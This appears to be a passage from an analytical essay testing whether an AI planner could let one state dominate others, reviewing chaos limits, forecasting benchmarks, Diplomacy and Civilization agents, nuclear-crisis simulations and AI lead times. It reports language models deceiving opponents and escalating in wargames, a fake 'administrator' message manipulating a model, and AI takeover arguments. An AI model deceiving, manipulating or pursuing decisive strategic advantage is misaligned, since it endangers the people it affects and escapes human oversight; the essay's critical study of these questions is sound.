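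People's behaviour is probably the hardest thing for Arvel to forecast. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, says in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that the typical Lyapunov time of this chaos is less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original after about a second. Heninger and Johnson say it is still unclear how much this affects a person's overall behaviour, but they think some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle.

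This is a weak objection to the planner as it stands. Arvel needs to estimate the chance that Brenn's leaders will back down from a blockade, which doesn't require copying anyone's brain. Diplomats have always made such judgements without knowing anything about neurons, and AI Impacts itself accepts that people are often predictable.

The objection is much stronger against a plan that depends on fine details. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell, in which a very powerful AI says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can build weapons to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of argument ridiculous because an unpredictable event would break the chain somewhere.

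### Why long plans may gain the least

Barak and Edelman (2022) make the best-known use of this reasoning against far-seeing strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until they are no better than a rule of thumb and a brilliant forecaster does no better than a mediocre one. Extra intelligence helps most before that point, on questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and advises people to focus on such questions. Barak and Edelman claim that all this is more likely true than false, not that they have proved it.

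They imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a long strategy that can't be justified briefly, so its board has to trust it blindly. They compare the second case to a queen sacrifice in chess, whose only explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in real life.

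A sacrifice can work in chess because a given move in a given position always has the same result. Suppose Arvel gives up a naval base in week 3 for a gain in week 25, and the gain depends on ten things going as expected in between. If each has an independent 70% chance of doing so, the chances multiply to less than 3%.

A long-range planner is hard to train for a similar mathematical reason. If the program gets a reward only at the end and may hit a dead end at each step, its chance of learning anything useful from one attempt shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Training would therefore take many attempts, and no government can rerun a real crisis.

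Barak and Edelman support their argument with a chart of weather forecasts, taken from an answer on the website Quora. It shows that forecasts have become more accurate over the years, but that accuracy still falls sharply the further ahead they are made. The chart illustrates their argument well, and the general pattern is not in doubt, but it covers only weather. They say that economic forecasting seems similar, without giving figures, and have no comparable chart for politics or war.

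The second is a set of cognitive test scores for Swedish men, from the army's entrance examinations. The table gives some of the averages, in standard deviations above the mean for all the men tested.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | +1.2 |
| Economists | +1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
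| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 |

Barak and Edelman take the lower scores of politicians and executives as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on processing information. If leadership depended mainly on that skill, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The data provide only limited support for this argument. Doctors don't score close to three standard deviations above average either, and nobody concludes that medicine makes little use of intelligence. Executives of large companies also score well above executives of small ones, even though decisions at large companies probably reach further ahead and affect more people. AI Impacts suggests a simpler explanation for the gap: leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and few people have them all. The scores also cover only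 the human range, so they provide little evidence about a machine far outside it.

The argument about horizons does not depend on the Swedish data. AI Impacts accepts part of it, but corrects it by adding that how chaotic a system is matters as well as how far ahead one looks. It concludes that a superior intelligence would have a smaller advantage than one might think, but that the argument does not show the advantage to be close to zero.

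### Winning without a long forecast

Some people are much better at pinball than others, despite the 12-bounce limit. Heninger explains that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He still concludes that chaos limits a player's ability. That doesn't follow from his calculation, which only covers how long anyone can predict the ball's path among the disks. A player who rarely sends the ball there can keep scoring, and the calculation doesn't set a maximum score.

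A planner can also prefer moves that don't depend on unpredictable events. For example, Arvel's offer of talks in week 25 scored at least +1 whatever Brenn did, but it meant giving up the +8 that a blockade might have brought. Safe moves like this suit a government that is already ahead, but world domination would come slowly to a government that relied on them.

Brenn can also deliberately make the contest less predictable, for example by arming militias that nobody fully controls. Complications helped Leela Chess Zero in the odds games, but in real chaos neither side can predict the outcome, which helps whichever side was going to lose.

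Another reply is that someone who can steer events has less need to predict them. If a player could correct the ball's path to within 0.1 mm before every bounce, the error at the next disk would be around half a millimetre each time, and the ball could go on bouncing among the disks indefinitely. The ball's sensitivity to small changes even helps the player, because a small push has a large effect. According to AI Impacts, steering a chaotic system requires pushes of the same kind as the disturbances, delivered faster than the Lyapunov time.

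So steering depends heavily on how fast errors grow between moves. Arvel moves once every two weeks. If errors double every week, Arvel can correct them when they have grown fourfold, which may be good enough. But if a clash between two patrol boats can turn into a war in two days, the next move comes too late. Unlike the pinball disks, Brenn is also trying to steer the crisis.

The most important reply is that a planner can replan as news arrives. Suppose each of Arvel's 13 moves relies on a forecast for the next two weeks, and each forecast has an independent 90% chance of being right. If Arvel fixes the whole plan in week 1 and one wrong forecast ruins everything after it, Arvel has only a 25% chance of getting through all 13 moves. If Arvel replans before every move, a wrong forecast spoils just that move, and on average 11.7 of the 13 moves rest on a correct forecast. If Brenn's staff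 also replan but are right only 80% of the time, their average is 10.4. Arvel therefore keeps its advantage through the whole crisis while forecasting no more than two weeks ahead.

Replanning gives Arvel a staff that makes somewhat better decisions every two weeks. It doesn't make a plan fixed in advance work, because the point of such a plan is to accept losses now for gains much later. If a surprise in week 9 removes the gain, the planner can find the best move in the new situation, but Arvel has already given up the naval base.

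### How far ahead people can forecast politics

How much better those decisions are depends partly on how predictable politics is. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports a 2015 finding by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues about superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

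Accuracy falls with distance, but skill can greatly extend how far ahead forecasts remain reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that politics behaves like pinball. By the horizon formula, being equally reliable five times further ahead requires raising the ratio of tolerable error to initial error to its fifth power. If ordinary forecasters began with a ratio of 10, superforecasters would need 100,000, and so a picture of the present 10,000 times more accurate. Reading the news more carefully seems unlikely to give anyone that much accuracy. A better explanation is that much of what ordinary people fail to foresee in the coming year is foreseeable, and that they make avoidable mistakes.

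That is good news for the planner's owner, at least over periods of less than a year. But it is a single comparison, and it doesn't cover predictions five or ten years ahead, which is how long a campaign to dominate the world might well take.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

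In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower scores are better). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

By July 2026 several AI systems had apparently matched superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. Those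 questions often concern one-off events, so they are closer to what Arvel needs than questions about economic statistics are.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. It has used a statistical adjustment since then, which it says gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), adds that the forecasters received the market price along with each market question. None of the 527 entrants, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, could be shown to beat that price. Some of the models' apparent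 foresight may therefore come from the market price they were given.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a live seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. In the Summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

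Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of its professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would mean a tie and a negative number means that the humans won:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
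| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The ten professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but by so little that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. However, four of the ten finished above every bot.

Across these results, the best AI forecasters roughly match the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. A planner at that level would give Arvel a real advantage over an ordinary staff, but little or none over a staff of superforecasters, except in speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

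AI forecasters can also practise in a way people can't. Their developers can give them only the information available before some past event, have them forecast it, and repeat this as often as they like with different instructions. Arvel could train its planner's general judgement this way on many past events unrelated to the strait.

The tests leave out much of what a planner has to do. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

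A planner also needs conditional forecasts. "Will Brenn send escorts next month?" is an ordinary question, but Arvel has to know whether Brenn will send escorts *if* Arvel declares a blockade, and what will happen if Arvel doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AI systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters.

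Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to declare blockades when a crisis is already going badly, so war may often follow a blockade that didn't cause it. Arvel needs to know what its own move would change. Forecasts of that are harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if Arvel had chosen differently.

### The check

Anyone judging a plan should ask how long each forecast in it must hold, and what happens if one is wrong. The answers matter more than whether the world is chaotic in general. A plan may hold for years if it relies on the date of an election or the repayment of a loan, but it may fail within minutes if it relies on what a frightened captain will do.

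A contest passes the strong form of the test if the planner can forecast reliably to the end, or if its plan works however the unpredictable events turn out. It passes the weaker form if the planner forecasts better than the opposing staff over the time between moves, and Arvel can correct a mistake before it does too much damage. The evidence should be a record of the planner's forecasts over different lengths of time, including conditional forecasts, compared with simple base rates and the forecasts of good human staff.

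The premise fails if the plan gives up something valuable early for a gain beyond the prediction horizon, if it needs a long chain of forecasts to come true, or if events can get out of control between moves.

The 26-week crisis probably passes in the weaker form. It lasts 182 days, well within the 300 days over which superforecasters still had some skill, and Arvel can replan every two weeks. Nothing in the forecasting records supports the strong form, and a campaign against one opponent after another would last far longer than anything the tournaments have tested.

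A good forecasting record is limited evidence that a plan built on many forecasts would succeed, because tournaments score each question separately. A forecaster who gets one question badly wrong loses only some points, but the same mistake can make the whole plan fail if it depends on every forecast.

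## Checking how present AI systems perform in wargames and long strategy games

In a strategy game, a player who predicts a rival's move must also choose a reply, and the rival is making predictions too. A forecasting tournament doesn't test this, because forecasters don't have to act on their forecasts and events don't react to what they say. Some games are much closer to politics than chess is, because they have several players, promises that nobody enforces, or hundreds of turns.

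### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. A player who controls a majority of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then all move at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but they can break their promises.

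In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling its opponents that they faced an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked second among the 19 players who played at least five games, which is a strong record but far short of winning every contest.

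Cicero begins each turn by estimating what the other players will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It starts from a model that imitates people, then shifts the odds towards moves that would benefit the player making them. If everyone else's play stays fixed, the probability of a move is proportional to

(how often people would choose it) × e^(value of the move / λ)

where λ sets how far Cicero trusts human habit over self-interest. Suppose people in Italy's position keep a promise to Austria 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and an attack is worth one point more to Italy. With λ at 10, the formula gives a 22% chance of an attack. With λ at 1 it gives 40%, and with λ at 0.2 it gives 97%.

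Cicero then picks the move that does best against these predictions. It passes its plan, including the move it will try to get its partner to make, to a language model, which turns the plan into a message such as a request for support in Bulgaria. Filters throw out messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero recalculates the plan every time it sends or receives a message.

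Cicero explicitly plans only one turn ahead. It treats each turn as a separate game and scores the resulting position with a learned evaluation function. It also ignores how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. It beat most of its opponents without the deep search that the claim of a decisive advantage from exhaustive planning relies on.

### Why seven players are harder than two

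Bakhtin and colleagues explain why Meta could not train the program through self-play alone, as AlphaZero was trained. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, suitable self-play methods lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. When players can gain by co-operating, self-play doesn't guarantee a strategy that works with people, even with unlimited computing power.

In Diplomacy without messages, a program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, because it didn't behave as human allies expected. Similarly, copies of a program that learned to drive only among themselves might all settle on the left side of the road. They would never crash into each other, but they would be dangerous in France, where people drive on the right.

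Meta solved this by keeping Cicero close to human play, which required records of about 125,000 games and 12.9 million messages. Arvel has no such records. If the crisis involves a neutral neighbour whose ports both sides need, Arvel can't work out what the neighbour would consider a fair offer just by computing more. It would need evidence about the neighbour.

### When the opponents know about the machine

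Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games and told the human players beforehand that a computer would take part. Cicero won 20 of them, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. On average, a copy won about 20% of the time and a person at most 6%. Cicero was clearly better, though the people were usually outnumbered and so had little chance to combine against it.

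By the end of a game, people could identify Cicero fairly reliably, and those who had played against it before did so better than newcomers. Knowing about Cicero changed how people behaved. They marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Human players who had planned a different move adopted Cicero's suggestion 10.9% of the time and another person's suggestion 21.1% of the time. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily have been chance, while starting as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through tactics.

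Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, and newer ones may well persuade better. But the result shows that tactics and persuasion are separate skills, which the claim treats as one. For Arvel, this means a planner can be excellent at moving the fleet and still fail to persuade a third state to join its side.

### Language models at the same table

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play the full game of Diplomacy with no special training. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against the same small model, Devstral-Small, which played the other six powers. The score rewarded survival, supply centres and an early win. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders broke the rules.

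No human took part in these games, and France is the easiest power to play. Smaller models tended to leave their units where they were, so Duffy and colleagues wrote prompts that told them more and more forcefully to attack. With no change to the model itself, Devstral-Small's record as France rose from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. Against passive opponents, it gained far more from being told to attack than Arvel could expect to gain from a little extra foresight. Nobody knows how the same prompt would do against experienced human players.

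Another experiment found a weakness that older planners didn't have. One model, playing Turkey, had to win over powers that all regarded it as an enemy. A message disguised as a compulsory order from the game's administrator worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest persuasion, and shifted the other power's attitude more than twice as much. The target was a small model, Mistral-Small, and stronger ones may resist. Still, if Arvel's planner reads Brenn's diplomatic notes, Brenn can write notes designed to manipulate it.

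Training for the game helps, but less than one might expect. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to play Diplomacy without messages. It controlled one power while copies of a rival program controlled the other six, and it won 22.3% of its games. The rivals included Cicero with its usual planning method switched off.

### Keeping to a plan for 300 turns

Diplomacy tests a player's skill at handling alliances. In the Civilization series, a player must sustain a strategy over hundreds of turns while building an empire, and can win in several ways, such as by conquest, science or culture. An early choice may not matter until a hundred turns later, which should suit a planner that looks far ahead.

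*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected agents from four families of language models to Civilization VI. The agents played 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents and won 3. All three wins were science victories in the easier of two scenarios.

The logs show that the agents checked on their rivals too rarely and failed to carry out many of their own plans. The agents saw only what they asked to see, and their instructions told them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning. They checked every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they didn't check at all during the last 20 turns. With half credit for partial completion, each model family carried out between 48% and 66% of the actions it had planned for the next few turns.

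A blog post about the project, *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, describes one defeat. The agent was well ahead by the middle of the game, but French culture had been spreading through its cities for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won.

Andrews and colleagues caution that some of the abandoned plans may have been sensible changes of mind, and they didn't show that more frequent checks would have won more games. They also had no simple scripted player using the same controls for comparison. A program from the previous decade did better in an older game. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) reports that a search program using the official manual won over 65% of its games against Civilization II's built-in opponent. The two games are too different to compare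 directly, but the older program could simulate moves before choosing one.

Simulating moves before making them seems to help language models as well. In *Digital Player* (2025), agents played a four-player Civilization-style game, and the two versions with a module for simulating possible outcomes took first and second place. Against people, however, the agents did worse in negotiations, partly because they hadn't mastered tactics such as applying maximum pressure.

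A new game is a harder test for language models because they can't have read much about how to play it. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested cheap models, well below the best available, on a new game. A model based on Gemini lost all 50 of its games to a program that followed fixed rules. Another cheap model won 20 of 50 games against the same program and drew 3. Some small models that made only legal moves lost to a player that chose its moves at random.

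Simulated businesses also test long-term planning. Andrews and colleagues mention one such benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, but point out that it tests long-term management separately from the other skills that Civilization requires in combination. Arvel needs a planner that can manage its own affairs for months while somebody is trying to defeat it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The closest match to the Arvel–Brenn crisis is a set of simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with no human players, lasting 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

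Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

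| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points |

Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate. An error of 85 points is hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. GPT-5.2 was also easy for Claude to predict in the games without a deadline, because it repeatedly announced restraint and then showed it.

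GPT-5.2 predicted its opponents almost as well as Claude did, yet it lost every game without a deadline, so forecasting accuracy doesn't explain who won. The two models differed in how far they escalated. Claude regularly threatened strategic nuclear attack, while GPT-5.2's highest action in a typical game without a deadline was only 175 on the escalation scale. In games with a deadline, that figure rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 won most of them.

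The forecasts failed when they mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won immediately. Gemini made a similar mistake twice, once just after noting that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike. The models could extrapolate from their opponents' past behavior but did not foresee when it would change, which a crisis planner also needs to do.

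Claude's deception worked for much the same reason. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of this and never adjusted, whereas a human staff might have caught on after the second surprise.

We can't conclude much from so few games. Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. Newer models may also behave differently. But the models' aggression fits earlier work. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than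 the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

### What military planners want from AI

Military staffs normally draw up several plans, called courses of action, and compare them before a commander chooses one. In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, Black and Darken (2024) of the US Naval Postgraduate School complain that staffs making this comparison concentrate on their own plans and pay very little attention to how the enemy might respond. Officers with similar training and careers also tend to think alike. Black and Darken hope AI agents playing the enemy in a wargame will find moves that such a staff would miss. They cite Schelling's remark that nobody can draw up a list of things that would not occur to them.

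Here too, the number of options is the main obstacle. Suppose Arvel has 12 ships with ten possible orders each, or a trillion combinations every turn. Black and Darken propose a hierarchy in which one program commands several groups of three to five units, and each group has its own manager. If Arvel's ships are split into three groups of four and the commander gives each group one of five general orders, it has 125 combinations to consider. Each manager then chooses among 10,000 combinations for its ships, so the total is about 30,000.

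With this saving, however, a plan that needs close co-ordination between ships in different groups may never come up, and the best plan within the hierarchy may not be the best overall. Black and Darken also report that earlier agents trained by trial and error had trouble moving from small scenarios to larger ones. Their own work is a research programme that doesn't yet compare the agents' plans with those of experienced officers.

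Black and Darken describe winning games as only the first step towards showing that an AI can help a commander. A study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, funded by the British defence ministry's laboratory and based on interviews with experts, reached a similarly cautious conclusion. According to Black and Darken's summary, existing tools could already handle jobs such as transcribing what players say, while generating courses of action was among the high-risk, high-reward uses.

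### How the rules choose the strategy

A planner trained in a simulator learns whatever its designers assumed. In week 25, for example, the blockade is Arvel's better choice only if Brenn is likely enough to back down. If the designers set that chance at 60%, the planner will learn to blockade and will average +4 in every test run in the same simulator. But if the real chance is 20%, the blockade is worth zero, and Arvel should have offered talks, which are worth +1. More practice in the simulator would only reinforce the error, because every game assumes the same 60%.

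Payne's simulation shows how much such choices can matter. Every game produced a winner, even when it ended in nuclear war, whereas a real crisis can leave both sides worse off. A planner trained in the simulation could therefore learn that a nuclear threat just before a deadline is a good way to win. To represent accidents, the simulation also randomly replaced some actions with more violent ones. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, since the model had chosen a less violent action each time. The models could also have made concessions but never did, so a planner that practised only against them would learn nothing about an opponent who is willing to compromise.

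A win in a simulator shows that the planner is skilled under the simulator's rules. That skill carries over to real conflict only as far as those rules match the world. The planner's score can't measure that match, so a win doesn't prove skill at real conflict.

Predictions of real opponents would be better evidence. For example, before each round of a trade negotiation, the planner and a team of experts could each assign a probability to each move they think the other government might make, and to "something else". Their answers would be sealed until the round ended and then scored. Both should see the same information, and their scores should be compared with that of a simple rule, such as predicting the same move as last time.

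If the planner's first choice were right 60% of the time and the experts' 50%, the test would need roughly 190 predictions from each to clearly distinguish the gap from chance. Brenn makes only 13 moves in a crisis, so this would take about 15 crises, or a much larger number of minor disputes. Even then, the test would show only that the planner predicts well. To find out whether its advice is good, officers would have to play against it in wargames where human umpires can accept moves that nobody listed in advance.

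### The check

Has anyone tested the planner against people who could adapt to it? Could those people do things that its makers had not written into the rules?

A planner passes the stronger test if it keeps winning against experienced opponents who have time to study it and freedom to surprise it, or if its sealed predictions of what real governments will do are more accurate than those of expert teams. It passes the weaker test if it beats such opponents under fixed rules. Cicero comes close to passing the weaker test, although its opponents had only minutes to negotiate each turn. The language models in Payne's simulated crises played only each other, so their victories are little evidence of how they would do against Brenn's staff.

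The planner fails if it wins only against copies of itself, weak programs or a game's built-in opponents. It also fails if a small change to its instructions or the scenario reverses its results, as happened in both the Diplomacy and nuclear games.

Losses in a simulator can also mislead. The Civilization agents lost partly because they failed to check available information, and a reminder built into the software might fix some of that. Their 3 wins in 23 games are weak evidence that no machine could plan a long campaign. But anyone who wants to rely on a planner in a real crisis needs evidence that it works, and none of these systems has yet passed the stronger test.

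## Checking whether only one side would have the planner

So far, Arvel has had a planner and Brenn has had only its human staff. The fifth premise is that this stays true until Arvel finishes its whole campaign. Whether it does depends largely on lead time, which is how long one actor has a capability before its rivals match it. Brenn may also have something useful that falls short of a planner, and it may discover Arvel's lead and act to end it.

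### How long leads last

Nobody publishes figures on planners for conflict, so the nearest evidence comes from general AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used this score to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best models overall. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier if the open model had to have the higher score. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag had been three months.

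The companies at the top also overtake each other quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held first place between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed there for about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

This count makes leads look a little shorter than they are. It includes some changes at the top that came from score differences small enough to be noise, and cases where one of a company's models overtook another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then o1 led for another 98, so the company held first place for 194 days in a row, slightly longer than the whole Arvel–Brenn crisis.

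### Why a secret lead could be longer

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models.

*How far behind are open models?* measures the first effect, using 17 tests. It measures the time between a closed model, one that people can use only through its maker, first reaching a given score and an open model reaching the same score. For example, DeepSeek R1 matched several of the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. The latest gap is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure could be too high, because outside companies sometimes run open models badly and some makers of closed models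 have had access to supposedly private questions.

Nobody can measure the second effect from outside, because a planner that Arvel's government builds and never releases won't appear in any ranking. But the lag of open models may also overstate Arvel's lead, because Brenn can rent a closed model or may have a secret project too. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, points out that a leader may not know such rivals exist.

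### Comparing the lead with the campaign

Suppose Arvel's planner is ready on the day the crisis begins, and Brenn gets an equal one four months later, in time for the last five of its 13 moves. If Arvel instead spends the first eight weeks of its lead testing the planner before the crisis, Brenn has one for nine of its 13 moves. A ten-month lead would cover the whole crisis and leave about four months for testing, but it would not cover ten such crises in a row, which would take five years.

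Arvel could try to save time by running several crises at once, since software is easy to copy. But it would have only one fleet for all of them, and the victims would have an obvious reason to join forces.

Arvel can also keep improving its planner. By the time Brenn matches the version Arvel had four months earlier, Arvel may have a better one. Both sides would then have planners, but Arvel would still be ahead, with an advantage that depends on how much better its newer version is. The earlier Hex results give a rough idea of that difference. Suppose the computing power behind the best planners grows tenfold a year, a rate invented for this example, and each tenfold increase adds 500 Elo points.

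| Brenn's lag | Arvel's lead in compute | Arvel wins one contest | Arvel wins ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.4 times | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 72% | 4% |
| 10 months | 6.8 times | 92% | 42% |
| 2 years | 100 times | 99.7% | 97% |

On these assumptions, Arvel would need a lead of about 11 months to have an even chance of winning ten contests in a row, and about two years to be nearly certain. GPT-4 led for just under a year, the longest of any model in Epoch's data. Real crises differ from Hex, so these estimates may not apply to them, and faster growth would make each month of lead a bigger advantage.

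### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of months could be decisive if AI speeds up progress in general. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that there would be no sudden jump by a single project. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his later reassessment, calls this a "soft takeoff" and describes it as roughly the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

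He began by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year gap shrinks to between three years and about four months. Four months is close to the lag that Epoch measures today, although progress today is presumably nowhere near 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

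He then explained how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose nine projects each make 10 discoveries a year and publish them, while a tenth project makes 12 and keeps them secret. After five years, the nine share 450 discoveries. The tenth has the same 450 plus its own 60, and its lead grows every year.

Leaks would narrow the gap, but Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, since it still depends on people working their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He thought investors or a government could support the secretive project for long enough, and put the chance that one project could take over at 30% or more.

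One objection is that the other nine could stop publishing and share only among themselves. They would then have 450 discoveries after five years, and the tenth would have 60. Kokotajlo replied that a large coalition leaks because so many people have to keep its secrets, while a single project can protect its own. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest if they united, but they rarely do.

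The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that progress depends more on computing power, energy and data than on a few clever people. All of these cost money, and a project that sells its inventions can buy more of them than one that keeps its inventions to itself. A project with more computing power than all the others together would already account for a large share of world spending, so it would look more like an alliance of states than a company. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could raise the money by taxing a booming economy. Arvel and Brenn are equally rich, so either could do this.

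Another critic pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from the largest countries. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it.

Kokotajlo later decided that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". He came to think that a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely the acceleration is shared. Suppose Arvel is six months ahead at today's pace. If both countries can buy tools that make research ten times faster, and both speed up at the same moment, Brenn can cover that distance in 18 days. If Arvel keeps its tools to itself, Brenn speeds up only when it reaches the same stage six months later. By then Arvel has spent six months working ten times faster, so its lead has grown to five years of research at today's pace.

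The original argument is about a lead in every kind of technology. Germany in 1939 would have had better tanks and aircraft than anyone in 1910, whereas Arvel has the same weapons as Brenn. For the argument to apply to Arvel, a lead in planning alone would have to be worth as much as 30 years of better weapons, and Kokotajlo gave no reason to think it is.

### Could Brenn use the same strategy?

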